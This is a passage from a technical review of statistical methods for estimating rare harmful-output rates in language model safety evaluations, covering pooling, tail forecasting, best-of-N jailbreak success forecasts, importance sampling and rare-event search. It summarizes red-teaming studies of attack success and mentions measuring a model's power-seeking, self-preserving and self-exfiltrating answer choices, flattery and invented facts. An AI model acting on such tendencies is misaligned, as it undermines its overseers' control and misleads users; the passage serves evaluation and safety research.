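*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares HiBayES with plain intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. According to its abstract, hierarchical estimates of the effect of extra reasoning moved a quarter as much as cluster bootstrap estimates when the amount of agent data changed. This stability is useful, but a strong prior would produce it even if the prior were wrong. In the four-category example, the tighter prior gives much more stable estimates.

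The mixed models that NIST recommends use more data. NIST's analysis covers 22 language models on three benchmarks, so it can estimate each question's difficulty from many models' results and the spread between questions from many questions. This lets the mixed model separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but on one task they were more consistent across attempts and their results varied more between questions. In harm testing, separating the two kinds of variation shows whether to spend the next budget on new prompts or on repeats. NIST asks evaluators to state which statistical model they use and to disclose its assumptions.

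Some evidence from real attacks also suggests that an intermediate amount of pooling predicts better than either extreme. For one of their two language models, Llewellyn and colleagues compared a single rate for all prompts, a separate rate for each prompt, and one rate for each group of similar prompts. On the attack that succeeded least often, the average error for held-out prompts was 8.4 with a single rate, 9.9 with separate rates and 6.3 with group rates. The separate version used a flat prior on every prompt and estimated a success rate of 7%, with an interval of 6% to 9%, when the observed rate was 4%. With 25 runs per prompt, flat priors raise an observed 4% to 7.4%, which accounts for the excess. The grouped version is less flexible than the hierarchical model above, since it estimates each group's rate without using data from the other groups.

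### Reporting a range over several priors

If two defensible priors give different intervals, an analyst can report the results from a whole set of priors instead of picking one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, build a method called HIP-LLM on this idea. Tasks belong to subdomains, and subdomains to domains. Within a domain, each subdomain's success rate comes from a shared Beta distribution:

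$$\theta_j \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(m\nu,\ (1-m)\nu\bigr), \qquad m \sim \text{Beta}(a, b), \qquad \nu \sim \text{Gamma}(c, d)$$

The concentration $\nu$ sets the amount of pooling, as the spread did in the logistic model. A large value keeps the subdomains' rates close together. The analyst chooses a range for each of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, computes the posterior for all combinations of their values, and reports the lowest and highest results as an envelope.

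They illustrate the idea with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10 and a Beta prior whose two shape parameters each range from 1 to 3. Their table gives a range of 0.31 to 0.38 for the posterior mean. Letting the two parameters vary separately, as the stated prior allows, gives a wider range of 0.29 (4/14) to 0.43 (6/14).

In the four-category example, an analyst who includes only the two priors on the spread would report an envelope of 0.23% to 3.3% for the category with 5 harmful responses, and 0.007% to 1.2% for the clean ones. The envelope's width shows how much the choice between those priors matters, but the result still depends on which priors the analyst includes. Including only priors with scales between 0.05 and 0.1 would produce a narrow envelope and the same bad interval for the exceptional category.

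HIP-LLM also changes the target quantity by weighting each subdomain by how often users are expected to need it. Under the looser prior, the four categories have average rates of about 0.28%, 0.28%, 0.45% and 1.5%, so the overall rate is 0.62% if they are equally common. It is 0.35% if only 1% of queries fall in the worst category and the rest divide evenly among the other three. HIP-LLM also allows for uncertainty in the weights by putting a distribution over them.

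The other change is to predict the probability of a run of future tasks without a failure. After 100 harmless responses, the probability that the next 1,000 will all be harmless is 9% under a flat prior and 30% under the Jeffreys prior. The choice of prior matters this much because long failure-free runs are likely only at very low failure rates, and a small sample with no failures does little to distinguish among those rates. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict the method to tasks in fresh sessions, because memory or tool use can make one failure lead to another.

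### Smoothing along checkpoints or turns

Some groups have a natural order, such as checkpoints saved during training or successive turns of a conversation. An analyst may then borrow only from neighbors, on the assumption that the rate changes gradually. Suppose an evaluator samples 100 independent responses at each of five checkpoints and finds 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0 harmful ones. A simple smoother gives each checkpoint half the weight and each of its neighbors a quarter:

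$$\tilde p_t = \tfrac14\hat p_{t-1} + \tfrac12\hat p_t + \tfrac14\hat p_{t+1}$$

At the third checkpoint this gives 3%. Since the neighbors had no harmful responses, they add nothing to the estimated variance, and the standard error is half that of the raw 6%:

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{0.06\times0.94}{100}} = 1.19\%$$

The smoother's 95% normal interval for the third checkpoint runs from 0.7% to 5.3%, which excludes the observed rate of 6%. The Clopper-Pearson interval based on that checkpoint's data alone runs from 2.2% to 12.6%. The smoothed rate for the second and fourth checkpoints is 1.5%, with an interval of 0.3% to 2.7%, although neither produced any harmful outputs.

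The narrow interval describes the smoothed curve, and the true rate at a checkpoint is a different target. Replacing each observed share with its true rate shows how far apart they are:

$$\text{bias}_t = \tfrac14\bigl(p_{t-1} - 2p_t + p_{t+1}\bigr)$$

The bias from smoothing is zero if the rate rises or falls in a straight line, and large at a sharp peak. If the true rates are 0%, 0%, 6%, 0% and 0%, the bias at the peak is −3 points. Over repeated samples, the smoothed interval would contain 3% about 94% of the time and the true 6% only 39%. More data would make this worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong value. With 1,000 responses per checkpoint and the same observed shares, the interval would be 2.3% to 3.7%.

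Smoothing reduces variance when its assumption holds. If all five checkpoints had the same rate, the weights would cut the variance of an interior estimate to 37.5% of its raw value. The assumption is hard to defend in this example, because six harmful responses spread at random over five equal samples would all land in the same one only about once in 3,000 tries.

A hierarchical version of the smoother models each checkpoint's log-odds as the previous checkpoint's plus a random step, and estimates the typical step size. It can preserve a sharp peak if the prior allows large steps. But five checkpoints give only four steps, so the prior on step size matters as much as the prior on the spread did for four categories.

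When the curve runs over conversation turns, errors at neighboring turns are not independent, because the same conversation contributes to both. Also, only conversations that continue reach the later turns. An attack that regularly succeeds on the third turn would also produce a peak like the one in this example, and smoothing would halve it.

### When pooling is justified

Statisticians justify pooling groups by exchangeability, which means that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect any particular group to have a higher rate than another. Pilditch's method requires this, and he suggests splitting a group more finely if its items differ systematically. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues pool coding in Python with coding in C++ but keep coding and law apart. They argue that coding and law draw on different skills and that a failure in one is weak evidence about the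 other.

Harm categories often fail this test. Developers train models harder against some harms than others, and may add filters for only a few of them. An evaluator who knows that a category was treated differently from the others should model that difference or analyze the category separately. Pooling is easier to justify for ten prompts that paraphrase one request, or for several random batches from a single prompt generator.

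Predictive checks can help with the choice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory tasks, fitted both separate and partially pooled models to success on five tasks. It selected a partially pooled model by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores how well a model predicts each result from the others. In its usual form, this check uses other results from the same task, so it measures how well a model predicts the tasks already in the data and provides little evidence about whether a new task would resemble them. When harm is rare, nearly every left-out response is harmless, so underestimating the risk in one dangerous category lowers a model's score only slightly.

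The normal distribution on category effects makes an exceptional category harder to see, because it gives a large departure from the average almost no probability unless the spread is large. A distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t, allows one category to differ greatly from the rest without implying that the others also differ widely. Four categories are too few, though, to measure either the spread or the shape of the tails.

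Pooling also distorts some conclusions more than others. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that averaging up through levels can obscure performance in specific domains, and cites a benchmark in which some models led overall but none led in every scenario. In the four-category example, the average over the categories is about 0.6% under either prior. A rule that no category may exceed 2% is much more sensitive to the choice of prior. For the category with 5 harmful responses, the upper end of the interval is 4.6% when the category is analyzed alone, 3.3% with the looser prior and 1.2% with the tighter one, so the category would pass only because the tighter prior assumes that all four categories are nearly the same.

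## Can a fitted tail predict rates below those observed?

Pooling and smoothing estimate rates for groups the evaluator has already tested. Developers also want to know about queries nobody has sent yet. A deployment can involve billions of queries, far more than anyone can test, so the worst of them is probably worse than any in the evaluation. Some researchers therefore fit a curve to the evaluation results and extend it beyond them.

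### A line through the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) aim to forecast the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries from a much smaller sample of $m$ queries. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior. An evaluation with no harmful output can still be informative if it shows that one query has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in a million.

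The method relies on extreme value theory. For many distributions, the highest of a large number of independent draws tends, after rescaling, towards one of three families of curves. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is close to exponential. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$ and assume that the scores have a tail of this kind. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries scoring above $\psi$, then for high scores

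$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

with $a$ negative. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation, then use the fit to estimate $\psi_n$ for a larger $n$. They expect a Gumbel tail because searching through more queries is a little like training for longer, and in training the logarithm of a model's loss falls in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power grows. This analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

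Suppose in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. On the line through these points, every tenfold increase in queries shrinks $-\ln p$ by a third. The table compares the forecast from this line with one from a normal distribution of scores that passes through the same two points.

| Queries | Highest rate to expect, straight line | Highest rate to expect, normal scores |
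|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| 1 billion | 45% | 14% |

The method needs precise rates for individual queries. In the 40-by-25 example, only two prompts have an observed rate above zero, and a rate of zero has a score of minus infinity. A line through those two prompts would predict that the worst of 4,000 similar prompts produces harmful output 98% of the time.

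### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured elicitation probabilities on two Claude models and their base models. Most of the tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word within it, because computing it takes only a single pass through the model. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for separate deployment sets of up to 90,000, and compared these with forecasts from a normal distribution fitted to all the scores.

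| Quantity forecast | Typical error, straight line | Typical error, normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 19-fold | 330-fold |

These factors come from the average error on a logarithmic scale. For the highest probability, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten. Given the average error, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

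The direction of the errors matters for safety. The straight line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, while the normal distribution did so 72% of the time. In a related test, the straight line's forecasts tended to be slightly too high, especially over longer distances. This may be because a rising straight line eventually reaches an elicitation probability near 100%. If no query can produce the behavior more than, say, 10% of the time, a long enough forecast will be too high.

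In a smaller test that came closer to what an evaluator would measure, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained the key word. Their forecasts of the highest rate among up to 10,000 queries were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for reusing the highest rate in the evaluation. When the highest rate rose from below one half in the evaluation to above it in the larger set, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

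They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating answers to two-option questions under 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer). Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were typically off by about 15%, or by about 55% when no system prompt in the evaluation had raised that probability above one half. These probabilities were much higher than those in the misuse tests, and a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict its behavior in open-ended use.

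### A forecast without an interval

The published forecasts are single numbers. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates, tests of whether the tail fits, and checks on whether the evaluation set captures the tail as future work.

If the tail is exactly straight, even the most efficient estimate of its slope from ten points has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32% of the slope. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the 1-in-100,000 query in the example above would run from about 0.02% to 15%, around the forecast of 1.7%. The interval for the 1-in-a-billion query would run from about 0.9% to 87%. Both intervals assume that the elicitation probabilities were measured without error and that the tail does not bend.

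*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind the straight line. One is that the tail stays straight up to the deployment scale, which is false for normal, lognormal, Pareto and bounded distributions. The highest of many normal draws tends towards a Gumbel distribution, but the normal tail still bends at any finite distance. Agreement with extreme value theory in the limit therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast at a billion queries.

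The forecast also assumes that the evaluation includes the kinds of query that will score highest in deployment. Suppose one query in 5,000 uses an unusual format that the model handles badly. A deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about 20 of these, but an evaluation of 1,000 would have an 82% chance of containing none. In that case the line would describe only the ordinary queries, and the forecast could be far too low. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* reports a case with natural prompts in which the highest deployment scores were above the fitted line.

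### From attempts to a power law

In a related problem, the queries stay fixed and the number of attempts at each increases. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the share of harmful requests that an attacker would get answered at least once in $N$ tries. Its method, SABER, assumes that the success rates $\theta$ of individual requests follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, as in the beta-binomial model.

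Call a request unbroken if all $N$ attempts at it have failed. For one request the chance of this is $(1-\theta)^N$, which is close to $e^{-N\theta}$ when $\theta$ is small. After many attempts, nearly all the unbroken requests have rates close to zero, where the Beta density is close to $\theta^{\alpha-1}/B(\alpha,\beta)$. Here $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability one. The unbroken share is therefore about

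$$\frac{1}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\int_0^\infty e^{-N\theta}\,\theta^{\alpha-1}\,d\theta = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha} = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The middle step substitutes $x = N\theta$, which takes $N^{-\alpha}$ outside the integral. A tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by $10^{-\alpha}$. The fitted values of α in their experiments ran from 0.15 to 1.44, so ten times as many attempts would cut the unbroken share by 29% at one extreme and by 96% at the other.

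Feng and colleagues estimate α from $n$ attempts at each request. To forecast the share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts, they multiply the share unbroken after $n$ by $(n/N)^{\alpha}$. They tested this on 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three kinds of attack, two target models and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rates, then used a random 100 of them to forecast success within 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a baseline.

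The baseline is easy to beat because it treats each request's observed rate as the true one, so it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. The task was also easy for six of the 12 combinations, where the true success rate was above 97%. Most of SABER's remaining errors were underestimates. The largest was a forecast of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. The forecasts for that combination had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points across repeated draws of 100 attempts, so random variation in the attempts probably doesn't explain the whole error.

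Feng and colleagues calculate an interval by computing the standard error of α and converting the two ends of its normal interval into success rates. This treats the Beta shape as known. When they tested the shape against the data, it passed in nine of the 12 combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. They attribute the exceptions to borderline results or to too many requests with rates near 0 or 100%. Passing means only that the test found no clear conflict between the Beta shape and the observed counts.

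Such a test reveals little about the distribution near zero, which drives the forecast. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that success over repeated attempts follows a power law if and only if the distribution of success rates behaves like a power law near zero. A hundred attempts can hardly distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from a rate of 1 in a million. The Beta distribution estimates how common such low rates are by extending the pattern among higher rates.

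In the 40-by-25 example, two prompts (5%) yielded harm at least once in 25 responses. The fit, which has an α of about 0.04, extrapolates from those two prompts and implies that about 24% of prompts like these would yield harm at least once in 10,000 responses.

### Same counts, different futures

If the rates for a large set of queries follow a Beta(0.3, 100) distribution, with a mean of about 0.3%, about 55% of the queries have rates below 1 in 1,000. Two other distributions could differ from this one only in the rates of those queries. In one, the rates are all exactly zero, as they might be if a filter blocked every harmful response to those queries. In the other, they are all about 1 in 4,480, the group's average under the Beta distribution.

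| Rates of the low group | Broken within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 | Within 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero | 17.6% | 41.9% | 45.5% |
| As in the Beta distribution | 18.8% | 51.3% | 75.0% |
| All 1 in 4,480 | 18.8% | 52.8% | 94.2% |

With 100 responses to each of 159 queries, the low group would produce about two harmful responses on average under the Beta distribution, and none if its rates were zero. The other queries would also produce many harmful responses, so this difference would be almost impossible to see. If the Beta distribution were true, it would typically fit the counts only about 1.1 times as well as the version with the zero rates.

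An evaluator with a much larger sample would have the same problem. Suppose they collect 100 responses to each of 1,000 queries and fit a Beta distribution. If the low group's rates are all zero, they would forecast that about 71% of queries produce a harmful output within 10,000 attempts, with a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 78%, but the true share is 45.5%. If the low group's rates are all 1 in 4,480, they would forecast about 75%, with an interval of roughly 65% to 82%, but the true share is 94.2%. In both cases, a goodness-of-fit test would rarely reject the fitted curve.

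These intervals account for random variation in the responses and queries, but they assume that the rates follow a Beta distribution. If the rates follow a different distribution, adding queries narrows the intervals around the wrong value, while adding responses per query would gradually reveal the mismatch.

Feng and colleagues describe an extension for requests that can never be broken. A share $\pi$ of requests have a rate of exactly zero, and the rates of the rest follow a Beta distribution, so success levels off at $1-\pi$ instead of rising to 100%. This is sensible where filters or hard refusals are in use. But clean responses alone cannot show whether a rate is zero or very small, so the estimate of $\pi$ still depends on the shape assumed for the other requests.

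### Forecasting without a curve

Angell and colleagues avoid fitting a tail. They take the share of evaluation queries whose rate of harmful output is at or below a threshold $\tau$, call it $F(\tau)$, and calculate the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds it:

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

This needs only independent queries from the same distribution. They estimated each query's rate with importance sampling, which samples from a less safe version of the model and reweights the results.

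The queries were 309 requests from StrongREJECT, each with 25 ordinary rewrites by another language model. Rewriting had a large effect on the rate of harmful outputs. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, one request had an estimated rate of 1 in 5,000, while its worst rewrite had a rate of 45%. A single wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond when users phrase the same request differently.

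Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to an evaluation set and the other 70% to a deployment set. Their plots show forecasts of worst-case risk close to the deployment results, but they don't report a numerical error. They also claim that the method can predict average harm on unseen queries, but report results only for the worst case.

The test is easier than the word "unseen" suggests, because the data were split by rewrite rather than by request. Nearly every request in the deployment set therefore had other rewrites in the evaluation set. The chance that all 25 rewrites of a request landed in deployment is $0.7^{25}$, or about 1 in 7,500. Holding out whole requests would have tested whether the forecast carries over to new subjects as well as new wordings.

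The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. For a threshold above the highest rate in the evaluation, $F(\tau)$ is 1 and the forecast chance of exceeding it is zero for any number of new queries, so the method cannot predict a query worse than any in the evaluation. Just below that rate, the forecast depends on one query. With one in 2,318 above the threshold, the formula gives a 90% chance of at least one among the 5,407 deployment queries. Even if the queries are independent, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the share above the threshold gives a range for that chance from 6% to nearly 100%.

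### Tested and untested distances

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues are the best evidence that a fitted tail can predict behavior outside the evaluation. They cover up to three orders of magnitude, and forecasts from 1,000 evaluation queries had about as much error at 90,000 deployment queries as at 10,000. But 100,000 queries per substance allow at most one non-overlapping pair of evaluation and deployment sets at the longest forecast range. The evaluation and deployment queries also always came from the same generator, whereas real users and attackers change what they ask.

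Extrapolating from an evaluation of 1,000 queries to a deployment of a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice the longest distance Jones and colleagues tested. They expect the method to "seamlessly extrapolate" to deployments too large to test, since a billion queries looks only a little further along a logarithmic axis. But the error from a slight bend in the tail can grow over twice the distance, and queries too rare to appear in any of the tests can dominate.

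A forecast can also be accurate at 1,000 attempts but far off at 10,000. Suppose the low group's rates in the table of broken queries are all 1 in 4,480. At 1,000 attempts, the Beta forecast is 51.3% and the true value is 52.8%. This 1.5-point error is about the same as SABER's average error in its own test. At 10,000 attempts, the Beta forecast is 19 points too low. Feng and colleagues did not test beyond 1,000 attempts.

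Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probabilities after release and refitting the line as queries come in. A developer who does this only has to forecast the next stretch of deployment, and can check each forecast against what happens before relying on the next one.

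## Can better sampling replace modelling assumptions?

Fitting a tail substitutes an assumption for harmful outputs that the evaluator never saw. The evaluator can instead change the sampling to produce harmful outputs more often, or to collect each response where it is most informative.

### Drawing from a substitute model

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) studies a restricted form of the problem. The model always outputs its most probable token, and the task is to estimate how often a random input makes it output a particular rare token. Importance sampling did best among the methods compared. Angell and colleagues apply the same technique to harmful outputs, but they fix the prompt and let the response vary.

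Importance sampling draws responses from a substitute model that produces harm more often, then corrects for the substitution. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the tested model gives response $x$, and $g(x)$ the probability that the substitute gives it. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 if not. After $k$ responses from the substitute, the estimate of the tested model's harmful-output rate $p$ is

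$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(x_i)\,h(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{f(x)}{g(x)}$$

A response that the substitute gives a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth. The estimate is right on average as long as the substitute can produce every harmful response that the tested model can. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{x\ \text{harmful}}\frac{f(x)^2}{g(x)} - p^2\right)$$

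The estimate would have zero variance if the substitute produced only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the tested model. Nobody can build that substitute without already knowing the rate being estimated, but a close approximation still greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

Suppose the tested model gives a harmful response to some prompt 1 time in 10,000, the substitute does so 20% of the time, and every harmful response has a weight of 0.0005. Among 500 responses from the substitute, about 100 are harmful, so the estimate is 0.2 × 0.0005, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is 9% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million responses to be as precise, and 500 direct responses would include no harmful ones 95% of the time. In practice, the savings in sample size are much smaller because the weights vary widely from one response to the next.

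### When the substitute misses a kind of harm

Now suppose the tested model produces two kinds of harm, and the substitute rarely produces one of them.

| Kind of harm | Rate in the tested model | Rate in the substitute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 0.0005 |
| B | 4 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 40 |

The true rate is 5 in 10,000. But 99.5% of evaluations with 500 responses from the substitute contain no harm of kind B and give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000. The evaluator would report a precise figure that is a fifth of the true rate. In the other 0.5% of evaluations, a single response of kind B adds 40/500 to the estimate, raising it to about 8%. These rare overestimates make the estimate right on average.

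The true standard error is about 0.57 percentage points, more than ten times the rate itself. When the sampled responses include no harm of kind B, the standard error the evaluator computes from them is about 630 times too small. Checking how evenly the weights are spread would not help, because all the harmful responses in the sample have the same weight.

Language models usually give every token at least a tiny probability, so the condition that the substitute can produce every harmful response is easy to meet in theory. Angell and colleagues also blend the tested model's token probabilities into the substitute's, which guarantees the condition but sets no useful limit on the weights. With a 10% blend at every token, a 100-token response could in principle have a weight of $10^{100}$. Drawing one whole response in ten from the tested model would cap every weight at 10, but 500 responses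 would still miss kind B about 98% of the time.

The best check is to also sample the tested model directly. In this example, 10,000 direct responses would contain about five harmful ones, while the importance-sampling estimate implies only one. If that estimate were right, the chance of seeing five or more would be less than 0.4%.

An evaluator could also blend the two models in graded proportions, measure the rate of harm at the blends where harm is common, and extrapolate the trend to the tested model. This again relies on a fitted curve, and it can also miss kind B. If the rate of each kind of harm changes steadily on a logarithmic scale, an even blend produces kind A about 0.45% of the time and kind B about 0.006%. Almost all the observed harm is then kind A, so the extrapolated rate is again 1 in 10,000.

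### Agreement with brute force

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on the 313 harmful requests and five models described earlier. They made each substitute by shifting the tested model's internal activations so that it refused less often. For each tested model, they chose one substitute using 10% of the requests, then used it for all 313. They compared importance-sampling estimates from 1,000 responses per request with brute-force estimates from 10,000 sampled directly from the tested model.

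Most estimates were close to the brute-force figures, and Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. They also measured flattery and invented facts in two models' answers, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behavior was rarest.

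The brute-force responses came from the tested models themselves, so they would include kinds of harm that the substitutes missed. For rates above about 1 in 3,000, the agreement is therefore good evidence that no substitute missed a large share of the harm on most requests. But the comparison left out every request for which 10,000 direct responses contained no harm.

| Model | Requests with harm in one greedy response | Requests with harm in 10,000 random responses |
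|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the comparison covers only about 56 of the 313 requests. The requests it leaves out have the lowest rates, where importance sampling would save the most but checking it would take a very large number of responses. Directly confirming one Phi-4 estimate, 5 in a trillion, would take trillions of responses.

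The brute-force figures are also imprecise when rates are low. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.05% to 0.18%. Because Angell and colleagues compared single estimates, their test does not show how often an interval built from the weights would contain the true rate. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack.

### Searching the tail by small changes

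Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a technique from statistical physics that needs no substitute model. It starts with an ordinary completion, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, with a preference for extreme values of some measured property $\phi$. Over many steps, the completions follow a tilted version of the model's own distribution:

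$$f_\lambda(x) \propto e^{-\lambda\phi(x)} f(x)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the sampling favors extreme values. The method repeats the sampling at several values of $\lambda$ and combines the results, reweighting them to recover the original distribution.

They tested it on a model with 8 million parameters, trained on children's stories, and measured how hard its completions were to read and how much probability the model assigned to them. Each method generated about 400 million tokens, and tilted sampling reached completions orders of magnitude rarer than any in 4 million direct samples. Some of the hardest completions to read were strings of one repeated syllable, to which the model still assigned high probability. The designers of the search would have been unlikely to look for this failure.

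The tail estimates were still changing when sampling ended. Doubling the number of steps changed some of them by nearly their own size, so Dorman and colleagues consider them probably right to within an order of magnitude. They computed intervals by resampling whole chains of completions, and warn that these intervals should be interpreted as coverage probabilities only with care. As with the cluster bootstrap, no resample can include a kind of completion that no chain reached.

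Harmful responses are also harder to search for than responses with extreme readability scores. A readability score changes gradually, so the sampler can move towards the extreme in small steps. A yes-or-no harm label doesn't show whether one harmless response is closer to harm than another. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother score that correlates with the property of interest, but the search would then depend on how well that score tracks actual harm.

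### A lower bound without a confidence level

Nazeri and colleagues give up on estimating the rate and compute a floor beneath it. A language model writes by choosing one token after another, so all its possible responses to a prompt form a branching tree. The probability of any branch is the product of the token probabilities along it, and anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate it exactly. If a search finds a set $F$ of separate harmful branches, then

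$$\sum_{y\in F} P(y) \le p$$

If a search finds harmful branches with probabilities of 1 in a million and 0.4 in a million, the rate is at least 1.4 in a million. The search can use any heuristic to decide where to look, because a bad heuristic only makes the bound lower. The bound is certain, so it needs no confidence level, and further searching can only raise it.

This certainty depends on the judge, because Nazeri and colleagues assume that once the beginning of a response counts as harmful, every continuation does too. Most of their experiments use a short list of words as the judge, which satisfies the assumption but would also flag a refusal that mentions a listed word. The bound also applies only to the temperature and the limit on which tokens the model may choose that were tested.

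The search ran on three models with a budget of 1,000 tokens per setting. With the same budget, direct sampling could draw only about 11 to 95 responses in the settings where it found no harm.

| Result of direct sampling | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| No harm (setting with the highest proven bound) | 0% to 10% | 1.3 in a million |
| 8.6% harmful | 2.4% to 20.7% | 4 in a billion |
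| 10% harmful | 2.7% to 23.5% | 6 in 10¹⁶ |

Even when direct sampling finds no harmful outputs, the search can prove that harm is possible and give a lower bound on its probability. When harm is common, this bound is too low to be useful, because a harmful answer can be worded in an enormous number of ways, each with a tiny probability, and a short search finds only a few of them.

A safety claim needs an upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs, and the method gives no useful one. Adding up the probabilities of complete harmless responses and subtracting the total from one would give an upper bound. But to prove a rate below 1 in 1,000, the search would have to list harmless responses with a combined probability of more than 99.9%.

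### Choosing the next prompt

An evaluator who can only sample the tested model can still decide where each response goes. Kher and colleagues do this when counting the prompts whose rate is past a threshold. If $\gamma_m$ is the posterior probability that prompt $m$ is on the wrong side of it, the variance of the count is

$$\sum_m \gamma_m(1-\gamma_m)$$

The next response goes to the prompt where it is expected to reduce this variance most.

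In the 40-by-25 example, with flat priors and a threshold of 5%, one more response to a clean prompt would cut the variance by an expected 0.0045, and one more to the prompt with a single harmful response by 0.0041. For the prompt with five harmful responses, the expected cut is almost zero because its rate is already very probably above 5%. The rule would therefore sample the clean prompts rather than the worst one.

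Kher and colleagues compared this rule with an even split of responses over 1,000 runs on each of four benchmarks. The rule needed 43% to 44% fewer responses on two sets of agent tasks and over 50% fewer when comparing two models' answers to 80 questions. On the harmful requests of JailbreakBench, it saved no responses at their chosen threshold, a refusal rate of 95%. Nearly every request seemed to be past the threshold, and confirming each one took many responses, so the rule divided the responses almost evenly. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it needed 54% to 84% fewer. They measured accuracy mainly against the posterior from all the stored responses, so the savings are in how many responses it takes to reach the answer given by the full sample and the prior.

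Uneven sampling makes the pooled share of harmful responses misleading. If the evaluator in the 40-by-25 example drew another 975 responses from the worst prompt, and a fifth of them were harmful, the pooled share would rise from 0.6% to about 10%, but the average of the 40 prompts' observed rates would still be 0.6%.

The best allocation also depends on what is being estimated. An estimate of the average rate over fixed prompts is most precise when the number of responses sampled from each prompt is proportional to $\sqrt{\theta_i(1-\theta_i)}$, where $\theta_i$ is the prompt's true rate. An evaluator who used the observed rates in that formula would stop sampling the 38 prompts with no observed harm and would never discover any harm they can produce. Neither rule adds new prompts, so neither helps much with a claim about a wider population.

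### Stopping when the interval looks good

Checking results during an evaluation creates a problem if the evaluator uses them to decide when to stop. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model's rate of harmful outputs is below 1%. After each independent response, they compute the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound, stopping and reporting success as soon as it falls below 1%. In the table, the true rate is exactly 1%, so every reported success is an error.

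| Harmful responses so far | Responses at which the bound falls below 1% | Chance of stopping here | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 473 | 2.6% | 7.6% |
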